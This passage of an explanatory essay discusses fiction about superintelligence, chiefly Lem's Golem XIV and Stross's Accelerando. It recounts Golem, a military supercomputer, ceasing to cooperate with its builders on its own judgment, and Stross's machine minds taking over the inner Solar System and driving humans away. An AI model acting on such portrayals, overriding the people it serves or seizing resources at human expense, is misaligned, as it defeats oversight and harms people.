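Prose writers have more freedom to leave out the contest. The Polish author Stanisław Lem did this in *Golem XIV* (1981), which consists mainly of lectures by a supercomputer, with a foreword and an afterword by fictional people. The American military builds the computer to plan wars. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, the computer stops cooperating because it considers war and violence illogical.

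Golem tells its audience that minds exist at different levels, with gaps between them, and that no mind can understand the levels above its own. A mind can try to reach a higher level by rebuilding itself, but it can't know beforehand what it will become or whether it will survive. Golem eventually falls silent, and the afterword offers only guesses about why.

Lem includes self-improvement and a prediction horizon, but his version is less certain than Good's to produce an explosion, because a machine that risks destroying itself at each step might reasonably decide to stop. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of success, the machine would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten.

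Lem wrote Golem's lectures, so Golem can't really be more intelligent than he was. He makes it seem more intelligent by having it simplify its thoughts for people and by ending the book when it stops lecturing. Vinge later left a similar part of the story untold in *Marooned in Realtime*.

The British author Charles Stross tried to depict the singularity directly in *Accelerando*, which he began publishing in episodes in 2001 and collected as a novel in 2005. He follows three generations of one family through the twenty-first century as machines convert the planets into computing material. Between scenes he reports how much computing the matter in the Solar System can do. Some of his characters still argue about whether the singularity has happened or ever will.

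The minds that take over the inner Solar System descend partly from automated companies and uploaded people. They trade in a system called Economics 2.0, which people can't join without changing themselves until they are no longer human. The remaining people have to leave because they live on matter that the new minds want, not because the minds hate them. Stross keeps the story intelligible by following the family, whose members can see what the new minds do to the planets but never learn what the minds are thinking.
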